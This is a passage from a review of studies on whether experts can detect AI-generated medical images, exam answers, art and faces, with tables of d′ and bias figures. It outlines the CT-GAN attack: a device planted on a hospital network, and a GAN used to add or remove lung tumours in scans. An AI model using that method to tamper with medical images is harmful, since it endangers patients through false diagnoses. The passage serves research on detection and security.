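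Myong and colleagues also asked the radiologists to classify 103 real images and 103 fakes as showing an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, a mass or nothing abnormal. They classified 73.7% of the fakes correctly, compared with 58.6% of the real images. For enlarged hearts, the figures were 83.5% and 48.3%. The generator may have drawn diseases in a more typical form than they take in most patients, as the typicality theory suggests. The gap could also arise if some of the real images were mislabelled, which would not affect the fakes in the same way.

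Fakes that build on a real image were also hard for ophthalmologists to spot. Bellemo, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Optical coherence tomography choroidal enhancement using generative deep learning*, used AI to sharpen the deep layers in scans from a common eye scanner so that they looked like scans from a more expensive one. Three ophthalmologists tried to tell the enhanced scans from real ones made by the better machine, and their majority verdict was right 47.5% of the time. The enhanced scans showed a real patient's retina and only the deeper layers were partly invented, so the ophthalmologists had less to find.

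The clearest evidence that how well specialists spot fakes depends on the generator comes from a test in which the same people judged images from two generators. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, Ioanovici, Feier and colleagues (2025) showed 32 Romanian gastroenterologists 24 images of bowel growths called polyps. Four were fakes from CycleGAN, a type of GAN, and four were fakes from a diffusion model. All the gastroenterologists recognised every CycleGAN image as synthetic, but they labelled the diffusion images synthetic only 22.7% of the time.

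The second figure overstates how completely the diffusion images fooled the gastroenterologists. They had a third option, "augmented", for real photographs that somebody had flipped, cropped or recoloured. The published counts show that they called the diffusion images real 38% of the time and augmented 39% of the time. So in most cases they suspected that something had happened to the image without knowing what.

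Fakes from other diffusion models were easier to detect. Sodmann, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, trained a diffusion model on more than 40 million frames of colonoscopy video and tested 53 endoscopists from 14 countries on 20 real polyp images and 20 fakes. The endoscopists correctly identified 66% of the fakes and 80% of the real images. Some said they were mostly guessing and relied on small cues such as reflections and blur, but the group did better than chance.

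In *GazeVaLM* (Wong, Tliba and colleagues, 2026), 16 radiologists judged 60 chest X-rays with 80.1% accuracy. Half of the X-rays came from RoentGen, a diffusion model that generates them from the text of radiology reports. At the other extreme, in *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* (Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, 2025), ten haematologists judged 2,880 images of single blood cells and were right 52.3% of the time. They could still classify the fake cells, as their usual job requires, and named the type the model was meant to generate in 98.6% of cases.

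The table puts the studies on one scale. Its values of d′ and c are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

| Study | Fakes | Fakes caught | Authentic items accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Chest radiographs, text alone | 56% | 92% | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Chest radiographs, from a real one | 34% | 92% | 1.0 | +0.9 |
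| Sodmann and colleagues | Bowel polyps | 66% | 80% | 1.3 | +0.2 |
| Myong and colleagues | Chest radiographs from a GAN | 58% | 76% | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Deltadahl and colleagues | Single blood cells | 56% | 49% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Luo and colleagues | Altered blots and tumour images | 39% | 62% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Bellemo and colleagues | Enhanced eye scans (majority vote) | 48% | 47% | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Specialists did worst on blood cells, blots and eye scans, where either the image contains little that could be wrong or most of it came from a real source. They did better on whole chests and bowel polyps, where a generator can get more wrong. This fits the view that specialists do better when a fake contains more clues, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

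### Small panels and selected fakes

A score near 50% on a small test doesn't prove that fakes are indistinguishable from the real thing, though teams often treat it as proof. In *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Controllable Palpebral Conjunctiva Image Generation Toward Hemoglobin Assessment*, two clinical experts each judged 20 images of the inner eyelid and scored 50% and 60%, and the researchers concluded that neither could reliably tell the difference. But an expert who is right 70% of the time in the long run would score 60% or less on almost a quarter of 20-image tests.

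In *Automated carotid artery atherosclerotic inflammation segmentation in PET using MSR-Net* (2026), five readers each looked at 20 pairs of scans and chose correctly in 54 of the 100 trials. The researchers note that the true accuracy could be as high as about 63%, and that so few trials can rule out only large departures from chance.

An average can also hide one reviewer's skill. In *CBMNet*, eleven dental reviewers judged 100 dental X-rays, half of them generated by a GAN, and scored 54.45% on average. Individual scores ranged from 41% to 72%. Someone guessing at random would get 72 or more right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so at least one reviewer could almost certainly see a difference between the real and generated X-rays.

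How researchers choose the fakes matters as much as the number of readers. Wong and colleagues had an independent radiologist remove X-rays with gross distortions or garbled text before the test, and Sodmann and colleagues removed images without a visible polyp. This is sensible if the images are meant for teaching, but it removes some of the mistakes that specialists are best placed to notice. Other teams did not hand-pick their images. *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* reports a test in which ten radiologists viewed 150 automatically generated CT images, and *Synthesizing realistic high-resolution retina image by style-based generative adversarial network* describes one in which 40 ophthalmologists viewed 50 randomly generated retinas.

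Sodmann and colleagues warn of contrast bias, in which an obviously bad fake makes the next one look real by comparison, and they used a single generator to avoid it. The diffusion polyps in the Romanian test may have looked more real because they were shown with CycleGAN images that nobody believed. The same could have happened with chest radiographs, where the fakes based on real images were in the same set as cruder ones made from text alone.

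### The mix of items and the effect of a warning

Most of these tests use equal numbers of real and fake items, though Wang and colleagues used four fakes for every real image. Such mixes are efficient because every reader sees many fakes, but they don't resemble a hospital's workload or a journal's submissions. Wang and colleagues note that the high proportion of fakes may have changed how watchful their readers were and how suspicious an image had to look before they called it fake. They also expect "fake" verdicts to be right less often where fakes are rare, because there would be more real images to misjudge for each fake.

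Researchers disagree about whether a warning makes people more likely to answer "real" or "synthetic". *Enhanced Magnetic Resonance Image Synthesis with Contrast-Aware Generative Adversarial Networks* cites evidence that medical experts in these tests tend to call too many images synthetic. The team therefore showed images in grids of six and required participants to mark three as real and three as synthetic, so they could not favour either answer overall. Yet most groups in the table leaned towards "real" despite the warning.

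Results can depend heavily on which specialists are tested, because individuals can lean in opposite directions on the same images. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, two dermatologists judged 200 images of skin cancer without knowing how many were fake. One caught 91% of the fakes but accepted only 51% of the real images as real. The other caught 54% of the fakes and accepted 70% of the real images. The first leaned toward calling images fake (c of about −0.7) and the second toward calling them real (c of about +0.2). The first was also better at telling the two apart, with a d′ of about 1.4 against 0.6. Both dermatologists were co-authors of the study, though neither had seen the synthetic images before.

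### No lay comparison

None of these studies included people from outside the field, so it is hard to tell how much the specialists' expertise helped. A score of 50% may mean that expertise doesn't help people spot fakes, or that the fakes had no flaws anyone could have seen. Specialists who score 80% may have used their knowledge of anatomy, or they may have noticed blur that a layperson would also have noticed. The cardiologists, for example, were helped by blurred colour, which people can see without knowing any cardiology.

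Some studies compare more and less experienced specialists. Ioanovici and colleagues found that residents got 62.3% right and senior gastroenterologists 59.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. They also cite a brain MRI test in which two specialist neuroradiologists scored 30% and 55%, while three radiologists without that specialty scored between 64% and 83%. Among the 53 endoscopists, the seven who had performed 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer caught significantly more fakes than their more experienced colleagues. The most experienced of the three ophthalmologists did best on the eye scans. The groups are small and the results conflict, but they give no sign that detection improves steadily with experience. Because even the least experienced readers had medical training, these comparisons can't show what that training contributes.

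Specialists who are warned that a test includes fakes also don't have to think of that possibility themselves, as they would at work. An endoscopist who catches 66% of fake polyps after a warning may catch far fewer on an ordinary day. Tordjman's X-ray study avoided this problem by warning participants only after they had made their diagnoses.

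## Tests in which specialists are not warned

When the 17 radiologists in Tordjman's study first looked at the X-rays, nobody had mentioned fakes, and they thought the researchers wanted a diagnosis and an opinion of the image quality. Radiologists, journal referees and exam markers nearly always work without being warned about fakes, so unwarned tests come closest to practice. They are awkward to run, though, because researchers have to hide the purpose and can surprise each participant only once.

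### How many radiologists noticed

The 17 radiologists came from 12 centres and took part between April and August 2025. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT, had made 77 of the 154 X-rays in the first phase. After the radiologists had rated the images, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven (41%) said some of the images were AI-generated.

The 41% figure is the share of readers who realised that the set contained any fakes, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. RSNA's press release words it as "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", which is easy to misread as radiologists catching 41% of the fakes. A reader had to become suspicious only once to count. If each fake had a separate 0.7% chance of arousing suspicion, 77 fakes would be enough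 for about 41% of readers to notice at least one. Real suspicions don't build up so neatly, but the calculation shows that the result is compatible with readers overlooking nearly every fake. It is equally compatible with the seven readers who became suspicious recognising most of them.

Even as a share of readers, 41% is a rough estimate, because the panel had only 17 members. The true share among radiologists could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 64%. The readers also had help that a radiologist at work would not get, because half of the images were fake and somebody asked them about oddities.

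Once told about the fakes, the radiologists sorted the same images with an average accuracy of 75% (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%). This figure can't be compared directly with the 41% who noticed the fakes before the warning, because the 41% counts people and the 75% counts correct answers in a test where guessing earns 50%. But the published numbers show that the warning helped. The best reader scored 92%. Even if all seven who had noticed the fakes scored that well, the other ten must have averaged at least about 63% to bring the group to 75%. So radiologists who had said nothing about fakes could tell them apart better than chance once they knew to look, although seeing the images a second time may also have helped.

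In a third phase, the radiologists judged 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, and got 70% right. The difference from 75% was not statistically significant. RSNA reports that scores in this phase ranged from 62% to 78%, but the abstract gives those numbers as the confidence interval of the average, so individual scores probably varied more widely.

Years of experience did not predict accuracy. Musculoskeletal radiologists, who specialise in bones and joints, did significantly better than the others. That fits the idea that specialists have extra clues, because several of the signs of a fake the researchers list are in the bones. In the fakes, bone surfaces were too smooth and fractures too clean, often breaking only one side of the bone. The researchers also list lungs that were too symmetrical, blood vessels that were too uniform and an even grain across the image. They caution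 that knowing these signs may not be enough to tell real from fake, according to Radiology Business' *Both radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays*.

Four AI models also did the sorting task. On the ChatGPT images, GPT-4o scored 85% and GPT-5 83%, both ahead of the average radiologist. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 59% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. On the RoentGen images, the models ranged from 52% to 89%. The two OpenAI models may have had an advantage on OpenAI's own images, and all four models are now old.

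### Cancers added to and removed from CT scans

Mirsky and colleagues had run a similar two-stage test seven years earlier, with much more alarming results. In *CT-GAN* (2019), they built a program that adds lung cancers to CT scans or removes them. The program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the centre, and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise to hide the blurring and pastes the cube back.

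With a hospital's permission, the researchers hid a small computer between its CT scanner and its image network to test whether an attacker could access the scans. Installing it took 30 seconds. The scans travelled across the network unencrypted, so an intruder could have altered them before any radiologist saw them.

Three radiologists with 2, 5 and 7 years of experience diagnosed 80 complete lung scans, at about ten minutes each, without knowing the purpose of the experiment. The researchers had added cancers to 30 of the scans and removed them from another 30. On the 20 untouched scans, the radiologists recognised cancer in 29 of the 30 readings where it was present and made no false diagnosis of cancer.

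The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added cancers. They judged that all of these cancers needed follow-up and that about a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. The researchers report average success rates of 99.2% for added cancers and 95.8% for removed ones, but these averages include the results of a prize-winning AI program for lung cancer screening. For removed cancers, the counts in their table suggest a slightly lower rate for the radiologists alone, who passed 95% of the removed nodules and 90% of the scans as clean.

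When the researchers asked afterwards, only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise near one removed cancer. The researchers suggest inattentional blindness as a cause, citing the gorilla experiment.

The researchers then explained the attack and gave the same radiologists 20 more scans, half of them altered. The attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 70% for added cancers but only from 95.8% to 90% for removed ones. (*Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) gives the later rates as 60% and 87%, which do not match the published paper.) One radiologist had found a pattern that revealed several of the added cancers as fake.

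After the warning, the three readers suspected that cancers had been removed but could not reliably tell in which cases. In the published answers, they together caught 2 of 30 removals and wrongly reported a removal in 5 of 23 untouched cases. Their confidence was also low, and the researchers think that a radiologist this likely to be wrong may decide not to report a suspicion at all.

The radiologist who had found the pattern also judged a cruder kind of fake. The researchers cut real cancers out of some scans, made the background tissue around them transparent and pasted them into healthy scans without adapting them to the surrounding anatomy. The radiologist caught all ten of these fakes but also called three of ten authentic scans fake. The pasted cancers cut through airways and had borders that did not line up, errors that a radiologist who had been warned about fakes could recognize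 from knowledge of anatomy.

Three readers is a very small panel. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more readers would probably not have changed the result, since the three agreed closely in their diagnoses. But only one of them discovered the pattern, which suggests that people can agree about which scans show cancer and still differ in how well they spot tampering.

### AI-written exam answers

University markers have faced a more realistic test, because they did not know they were in a study. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues set up accounts for 33 invented students at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. Under these names they submitted 63 sets of answers by GPT-4 to online exams in five undergraduate psychology modules, about 5% of the scripts. They removed reference lists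 and added minimal formatting to the essays, but changed nothing else.

Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts for any kind of poor practice or misconduct, so 94% went undetected. Two of the flags mentioned AI, and if only those count as detections, 97% went undetected. All four flagged scripts came from short-answer exams, and markers flagged none of the 17 longer essays.

The AI scripts scored on average about half a degree class higher than those of real students, and only 16% of student submissions beat the typical AI script on the same module. The exception was the one final-year module, where the AI scripts scored below most students, but that module had only three AI scripts. The School had advised its markers to look out for answers that seemed "too good to be true", but the quality of the AI scripts evidently did not make the markers suspicious.

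Some markers did think of AI, despite the 94% figure. ChatGPT was in the news daily, virtually all the markers knew that it threatened exams, and some had run exam questions through it to compare its answers with a script they suspected. The figure also leaves out suspicions that markers did not report, perhaps for lack of proof. It is impossible to calculate d′, because students had probably used AI for some of the 1,134 real submissions too, and nobody knows which ones.

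*Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test in a third-year algorithms course at ETH Zurich. The researchers slipped solutions by GPT-4o and o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, in among the 134 and 122 student submissions for two take-home exams. The graders were doctoral students and former students who had finished near the top of the course. The researchers chose the best of three attempts at each exercise and removed obvious signs of AI, such as surplus headings and bullet points, which made the test harder than the one at Reading.

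The grader of one of the eight exercises became suspicious. The other graders said they could not tell the AI solutions from students' work, even after the researchers told them which solutions were AI-generated. GPT-4o narrowly failed both exams, scoring 46% on the one with a pass mark of 50% and 56% on the one with a pass mark of 60%. o1-preview passed them with 62% and 92%, respectively.

The graders were expert enough to find plenty of mistakes. GPT-4o's answers contained unjustified claims in seven of the eight exercises, but students make these too, so the graders took them for the errors of a weak student. A mistake in the content exposes a fake only if authentic items seldom contain that kind of mistake. Bad proofs are quite normal in real exams, so they are not strong evidence of a fake in the way that an anatomically impossible spine is in an X-ray.

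Marks for AI work also depend heavily on the task. *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content in Digital Health* (Wani, Liem and colleagues, 2026) reports that academics who did not know the origin of each submission gave ChatGPT's work an average of 69% for reflective essays, 42% for database programming and 7% for coding clinical scenarios. A student who submitted the clinical scenario answers would fail even if nobody recognised them as ChatGPT's.

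Admissions may be an exception to the pattern of AI writing going undetected and scoring well. As the title of *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) indicates, AI-written essays fare worse there. The penalty doesn't prove that readers recognized the AI writing, since a reader can dislike a bland essay without suspecting AI. Unlike Scarfe and colleagues, the researchers had essays submitted before ChatGPT was available, which they used to check how often detection software wrongly flags human writing.

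### What a warning recovers

A specialist can miss a fake by never considering whether it is real, or by considering it and judging wrongly. A warning prompts every specialist to consider the question, so any fakes they still miss must be due to wrong judgments.

| Test | Without a warning | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tordjman's study, wholly generated X-rays | 7 of 17 readers noticed that there were fakes | 75% of images sorted correctly |
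| Mirsky and colleagues, added cancers | 99% of attacks succeeded | 70% succeeded |
| Mirsky and colleagues, removed cancers | 96% succeeded | 90% succeeded |
| Scarfe and colleagues, exam scripts | 94% of AI scripts escaped a flag | Not tested |
| Ding and colleagues, exam solutions | One grader became suspicious | Other graders said they still could not tell |

For added cancers, the warning helped specialists catch about 29 more of every 100 fakes, but they still missed 70. Most of their misses were therefore failures to recognize a fake even when warned. For removed cancers, they caught only about six more in 100, and the false alarms suggest that skill had little to do with even these. The warning seems to have helped much more with Tordjman's X-rays. Before it, ten of the readers had not reported any fakes. After it, the readers as a whole caught about three-quarters of the fakes, if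 they were as accurate on fakes as on real images.

As in the warned tests, the difference probably comes from how much of the fake a specialist can check. A removed cancer leaves only a small patch of healthy-looking lung, so even a radiologist who knows that something may be missing has no visible abnormality to inspect.

These comparisons are approximate. In the CT experiment, an attack before the warning counted as successful if the radiologist gave the wrong diagnosis, whereas after the warning the radiologists had to judge whether the scans were authentic. The scans were also different, and the share of altered ones fell from three-quarters to half. The ETH graders were never tested and only gave an opinion afterward.

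If experts miss fakes because they attend to the wrong things or presume that others are honest, a warning should help, and for generated X-rays it did. Neither theory easily explains the fakes that specialists still miss after a warning. In those cases, it is more likely that the specialists have never learned the cues, or that the fakes contain none that a person can see.

The Reading test also suggests that general knowledge of AI fakes is a weak substitute for a warning about a particular set of items, since the markers had that knowledge and still flagged almost nothing. Radiologists who have read about Tordjman's study may now be warier than those who took part in it, so results from unwarned tests may become outdated as awareness spreads, even if the generators stay the same.

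### The cost of constant suspicion

If warnings help, an employer might tell its staff to suspect everything. *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments* (Kofinas, Tsay and Pike, 2025) gives some idea of how that could affect honest people. The researchers recruited eight experienced academics at two British business schools and told them that some of the coursework they were about to mark involved AI. Working in pairs, the academics each marked 21 texts: nine by students, nine versions of the same texts modified by ChatGPT 3.5, and three that ChatGPT had written from scratch.

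The pairs identified between 33% and 86% of the texts correctly, but "unsure" counted as wrong. One pair that scored 33% gave a definite answer on only seven texts and was right on all seven, with some prompting from the researchers. The pair that scored 86% made no wrong accusations. One of its members led two of the modules and taught groups of about 20, and both members relied on the small, individual imperfections in students' writing. The two pairs at the other university wrongly accused students in 6 of 18 judgments of unaltered work.

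Suspicion may also have lowered marks. Each university supplied three texts that had originally earned first-class marks of about 70 or more. Three of the four pairs of markers gave every one of them only 52 to 62. Kofinas and colleagues suspect that the markers deducted points, perhaps unconsciously, from work that seemed too perfect to be a student's.

Chance could also account for part of the drop. Texts chosen for unusually high marks tend to score lower when marked again, and those chosen for low marks tend to score higher. One text that had originally failed received 52 from one pair and 48 from another. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a second group of academics to mark the same texts without hearing about AI. The study had eight markers and used an early version of ChatGPT, so it is better evidence that a danger exists than of how large it is.

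Checking for fakes also takes time. The radiologist who judged the pasted cancers took about two hours just to decide whether 20 scans were authentic, or six minutes each. A diagnosis in the main experiment took about ten minutes. A radiologist who had to do both for every scan would get through far fewer in a day, and nearly all of them would be genuine. The ETH graders similarly reported that refuting a confident but false argument was slower and more tiring than confirming a correct one.

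### Testing people without telling them

Researchers usually have to tell participants what a study involves before they agree to take part. Researchers running an unwarned test cannot fully do this, because a consent form that mentions fakes would warn the participants.

At Reading, the lead of the university's ethics committee classed the project as quality assurance, which did not need research ethics review. Senior managers approved it, but the markers never gave consent. The researchers paid for extra marking to cover the added scripts. Afterwards they explained the study to the markers in two sessions and found them supportive. A university has good reason to check its own exams, much as a company may send its staff fake phishing emails, but the markers could not refuse, and the published result is a judgment of their work. Ding and colleagues also kept their test secret from the graders,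 but after grading they asked permission to use the results, and every grader agreed.

A secret test in a hospital could also harm patients, because a fake scan in the live queue would take up time that a real patient needs, and a false finding might end up in somebody's record. The two radiology studies avoided this by using archived and generated images outside patient care. The radiologists knew they were in a study, but not its purpose. That may have made them more careful than usual, or reassured them that somebody had already checked the images. Of these tests, only those at Reading and ETH took place during the specialists' ordinary work.

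## Specialists and other people judged on the same fakes

Some researchers have tested specialists and non-specialists on the same fakes of kidney tissue, skin disease, teeth, photographs, paintings, faces and music, and the results conflict.

Nobody can assign people at random to become dermatologists, and dermatologists differ from other people in age, motivation and how often they see AI images. A gap between the two groups' results may come from any of these differences rather than from expertise.

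### Students who know tissue slides

Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, dealt with this problem better than most. They chose histology, the study of tissue under a microscope, because people have either worked with tissue images or probably never seen one, whereas nearly everyone has looked at thousands of faces. They recruited only undergraduates at German universities so that the groups would be similar in age and education. Of those who finished, 526 had experience of histology from biomedical courses and 290 had none.

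Each student judged 16 images of mouse kidney, eight genuine and eight fake, and knew that some were fake. The fakes came from Stable Diffusion, which the researchers had adapted using either three or 15 genuine images.

The students with experience classified 69.3% of the images correctly and the others 54.5%. Neither group leaned noticeably towards "real" or "fake", and d′ was about 1.0 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. The median scores were 75% and 56%, so the gap did not come from a few outstanding people. Ten of the experienced students got all 16 images right. If every experienced student had had the group's average ability, only one or two would have done so by luck.

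The published odds ratios also show roughly how each group did on the two kinds of fake.

| | Students with histology experience | Students without |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine images accepted | 69% | 54% |
| Fakes caught, generator adapted with 3 images | about 76% | about 62% |
| Fakes caught, generator adapted with 15 images | about 63% | about 49% |

The students without experience were guessing on the better fakes. They called 49% of these fakes AI-generated, but also 46% of the genuine images. The experienced students found the better fakes harder too, but their lead stayed at about 14 points. The extra-clues theory implies that specialists' advantage shrinks as generators improve, but it did not shrink over this small range of quality.

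Hartung and colleagues think the inexperienced students beat chance because the fakes had a generally artificial look. The researchers did not ask the experienced students which extra clues they used. Those students took slightly longer over each image (a median of 7.4 seconds against 7.0), perhaps because they were checking more.

The students described as experts in the title were undergraduates with an average age of 23. The researchers expect an experienced pathologist to do better. The fakes are also weak by current standards, and the researchers point out that a real forger could use far more training images, generate hundreds of fakes and submit only the most convincing. The result shows that knowing a subject can help people spot fakes, but it doesn't show how much it would help a pathologist judge a fake made today.

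### One photograph of vitiligo

Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *When expertise fails*, found the opposite among dermatologists, using vitiligo, a disease that destroys pigment cells and leaves white patches on the skin. The 31 participants were nine residents (doctors in their first years of specialist training), 19 senior dermatologists with more than five years of practice and three nationally recognised vitiligo specialists.

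Each doctor judged four images of faces with vitiligo without knowing how many were fake. Three were real photographs from the web. The fourth was the first image ChatGPT-5 produced from a one-sentence request. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| | Called the AI image AI-generated | Called a real photograph AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 8 of 9 | 12 of 27 |
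| Senior dermatologists | 8 of 19 | 34 of 57 |
| Vitiligo specialists | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |

The researchers then revealed the answers and asked each doctor what gave the fake away. All three specialists named the hair. Vitiligo often destroys the pigment cells in hair follicles too, so hair growing from a white patch tends to turn white. In the fake, the eyebrows, moustache and stubble were dark on white skin. None of the residents mentioned this, and instead spoke of texture, digital noise or a sense that something looked off.

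Shapiro and colleagues conclude that the specialists had the knowledge to expose the fake but may not have applied it. They hypothesise that years of practice train dermatologists to recognise a disease quickly, and that the specialists recognised vitiligo and did not check whether the picture was possible. This resembles the attention theory, in which experts miss fakes because they are doing their usual job.

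The false alarms complicate that explanation. Residents called 20 of their 36 images AI-generated, seniors 42 of 76 and specialists 6 of 12, so all three groups answered "AI" about half the time, but the experienced doctors suspected the wrong pictures. One possible reason is that at least one of the real photographs was a stock picture and another came from a news feature, and such pictures may look more polished than the clinical photographs dermatologists usually see.

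Naming the flaw after learning that the picture is fake is also easier than noticing it unprompted, because the viewer then knows there is something to find. The researchers gave the same image to several AI models, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it real. Once told that it was fake, the model listed all five flaws that the researchers had identified in advance. The specialists' answers show that they knew how vitiligo affects hair, not whether they would have rejected the picture if they had thought about the hair. The hair doesn't always turn white, so a specialist who had seen exceptions might reasonably have let it pass.

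The larger problem is that the result rests on one fake, and a second image with different flaws could have reversed it. The main comparison, of the residents with all 22 experienced doctors, gives a p-value of 0.015. Leaving out the three specialists raises it to about 0.04, above the threshold the researchers set to allow for several comparisons. Age could also explain the result, since the residents were all younger than the experienced doctors. The odds of catching the fake fell by about 12% with each year of age, and younger doctors may have seen more AI images. Shapiro and colleagues say that they cannot separate age from experience in their data.

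A better test of whether specialists have knowledge they don't use would show doctors many images and ask half of the doctors to check particular signs, such as hair colour, before judging whether each image is real. If they do, the checklist should help specialists much more than residents.

### Smiles and stock photographs

Dentists also did worse than people with less experience. *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes* (Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 dentists, 63 dental students and 149 lay people in Brazil. The researchers asked ChatGPT to edit photographs of three patients before orthodontic treatment, giving each patient a realistic perfect smile. Participants saw these images along with the real photographs from before and after treatment, and said whether AI had created each one.

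| | AI smiles called AI | Real results called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentists | 39% | 12% | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Dental students | 49% | 2% | 2.1 | +1.1 |
| Lay people | 41% | 7% | 1.3 | +0.8 |

All three groups leaned heavily towards answering "real". They did not differ significantly in how many AI smiles they caught, so the dentists came last mainly because they rejected more of the real results. The researchers suggest that the students may have done well because they are used to AI and have recently had diagnostic training. But the test had only three patients, so a dentist who judged one real result fake would have lost a third of their specificity score.

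Knowing about teeth may not help much here. Orthodontists try to produce straight, even teeth, so an AI smile can look like a very good result. On average, participants rated the AI smiles 79 out of 100 for attractiveness and the real results 38, and the dentists also preferred the AI smiles.

For ordinary photographs, professional experience seems to help slightly. In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) showed 161 people 24 AI images, made with Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly, and eight stock photographs. The pictures were of people, landscapes, everyday scenes and objects. The 71 visual professionals caught 62% of the AI images, and the 90 other people caught 60%. The professionals accepted 83% of the real photographs as real, and the others accepted 75%.

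These figures give a d′ of about 1.2 for the professionals and 0.9 for everyone else. The professionals did better mostly because they recognised more real photographs as real, which helps anyone who has to avoid false accusations. They let through almost as many fakes as the other participants did, and found the AI images slightly more credible.

The researchers counted as professionals anyone who reported formal education or at least two years of work in fields such as photography, film, design or advertising. The category therefore included both graphic designers with two years of experience and picture editors, who are more likely to have checked whether a news photograph was real.

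### Artists and AI art

The strongest evidence that professionals do better comes from art. In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, including anime, oil painting and watercolour. They also made 350 images in the same styles with five generators, using prompts based on the human works. Each participant judged 20 images from a pool that also included touched-up human and AI works.

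| | Participants | AI images caught | Human art called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-artists | 177 | 59% | 41% | 0.5 |
| Professional artists | 3,803 | 75% | 24% | 1.4 |
| Expert artists | 13 | 85% | 21% | 1.9 |

The scores exclude images that participants had seen before and answers of "not sure". The 13 expert artists were professionals whom the research team knew to have experience identifying AI images, so they had both subject expertise and detection skill. The difference between the second and third rows reflects detection skill more than subject expertise.

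Ha and colleagues also found that professionals judging anime pictures mostly mentioned hands, hair, eyes and lines, and that in fantasy art they noticed armour that should have been symmetrical but wasn't. The researchers gave the experts six AI images that had fooled the most professionals and asked how they would identify them as AI-generated. The experts pointed to things that a person working with real materials would not or could not do. One sketch had marks of both pencil and charcoal, which artists rarely combine. One "watercolour" had white on top of dark, but watercolour is transparent, so painters cannot cover a dark area with white and normally leave the paper bare where they want white.

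These are errors of content in the sense of the extra-clues theory. Someone who has never painted in watercolour could look closely at the white marks and find nothing wrong with them. Like the vitiligo specialists, the experts knew that the six images were fake when they explained the flaws. Unlike those specialists, they had caught 85% of the AI images in the main test, before being told which ones were fake.

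The same knowledge produced false alarms. In a human artist's painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch did not quite line up with the latch. Experts took the artist's ordinary mistake for an AI error. The ETH graders, by contrast, mistook AI errors for students' errors.

The artists may have done better partly because they were more motivated. They volunteered through artists' groups on social media, and AI art threatens their income, while the non-artists were crowdworkers paid two dollars for ten minutes. The artists also spent longer on each image. But motivation should help with both cartoons and paintings, and the artists' lead was larger for cartoons (82% correct against 64%) than for oil and acrylic paintings (66% against 57%). That suggests that their knowledge mattered, or that they had seen more AI cartoons.

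The experts did worst on images from Firefly, the newest of the five generators, catching 65% of them. They caught between 87% and 96% from each of the other four. Professional artists without the experts' special experience caught 75% of the Firefly images. Ha and colleagues think the experts had become tuned to the faults of popular generators. The Firefly percentages are based on only about 23 images, so the experts' dip could be partly chance, but the feedback theory would predict it.

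### Police officers and super-recognisers

Most adults are good at recognising faces, so the specialists in this field are super-recognisers, people with unusual ability. Some police forces look for them among their officers.

Ramon, Vowels and Groh (2024) tested whether super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, are also better at spotting deepfake videos. They used clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, an earlier public contest for detection software. In one experiment participants saw two videos and picked the fake, and in another they judged single videos. Super-recognisers did not differ significantly from other people in either experiment. Among Berlin police officers, detailed scores on a face recognition test that uses real police material did not predict how well they spotted deepfakes. The rank correlation was 0.12 for pairs of videos and −0.03 for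 single ones.

The study leaves open whether police work itself helps, because the main comparison group combined ordinary officers with members of the public. The researchers also caution that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Super-recognisers excel at matching still images of faces, but movement in the videos may have given everyone else clues that offset this advantage. A flickering edge or a mismatch with the body might also reveal a face swap, and noticing either has little to do with knowing whose face it is.

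*Too good to be true*, the experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which super-recognisers distrusted very average faces, used 200 still images of faces, half of them AI-generated. The 36 super-recognisers scored 57.3% and the 89 control participants 50.7%, according to Dolan (2026) in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*. The controls were motivated and better than average at recognising faces. The super-recognisers led a typical sample by more, 15 points according to *Too good to be true*, which implies that typical people scored about 42%. That is below chance, so they probably took the AI faces for the more human ones, as Miller's participants did.

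A score of 57% is weak for people chosen for exceptional ability, and far below what they achieve with real faces. But the researchers had removed faces with obvious flaws, according to UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, so the test measured how well people do without easy clues. The groups' scores also overlapped a good deal, and some of the best detectors were not super-recognisers.

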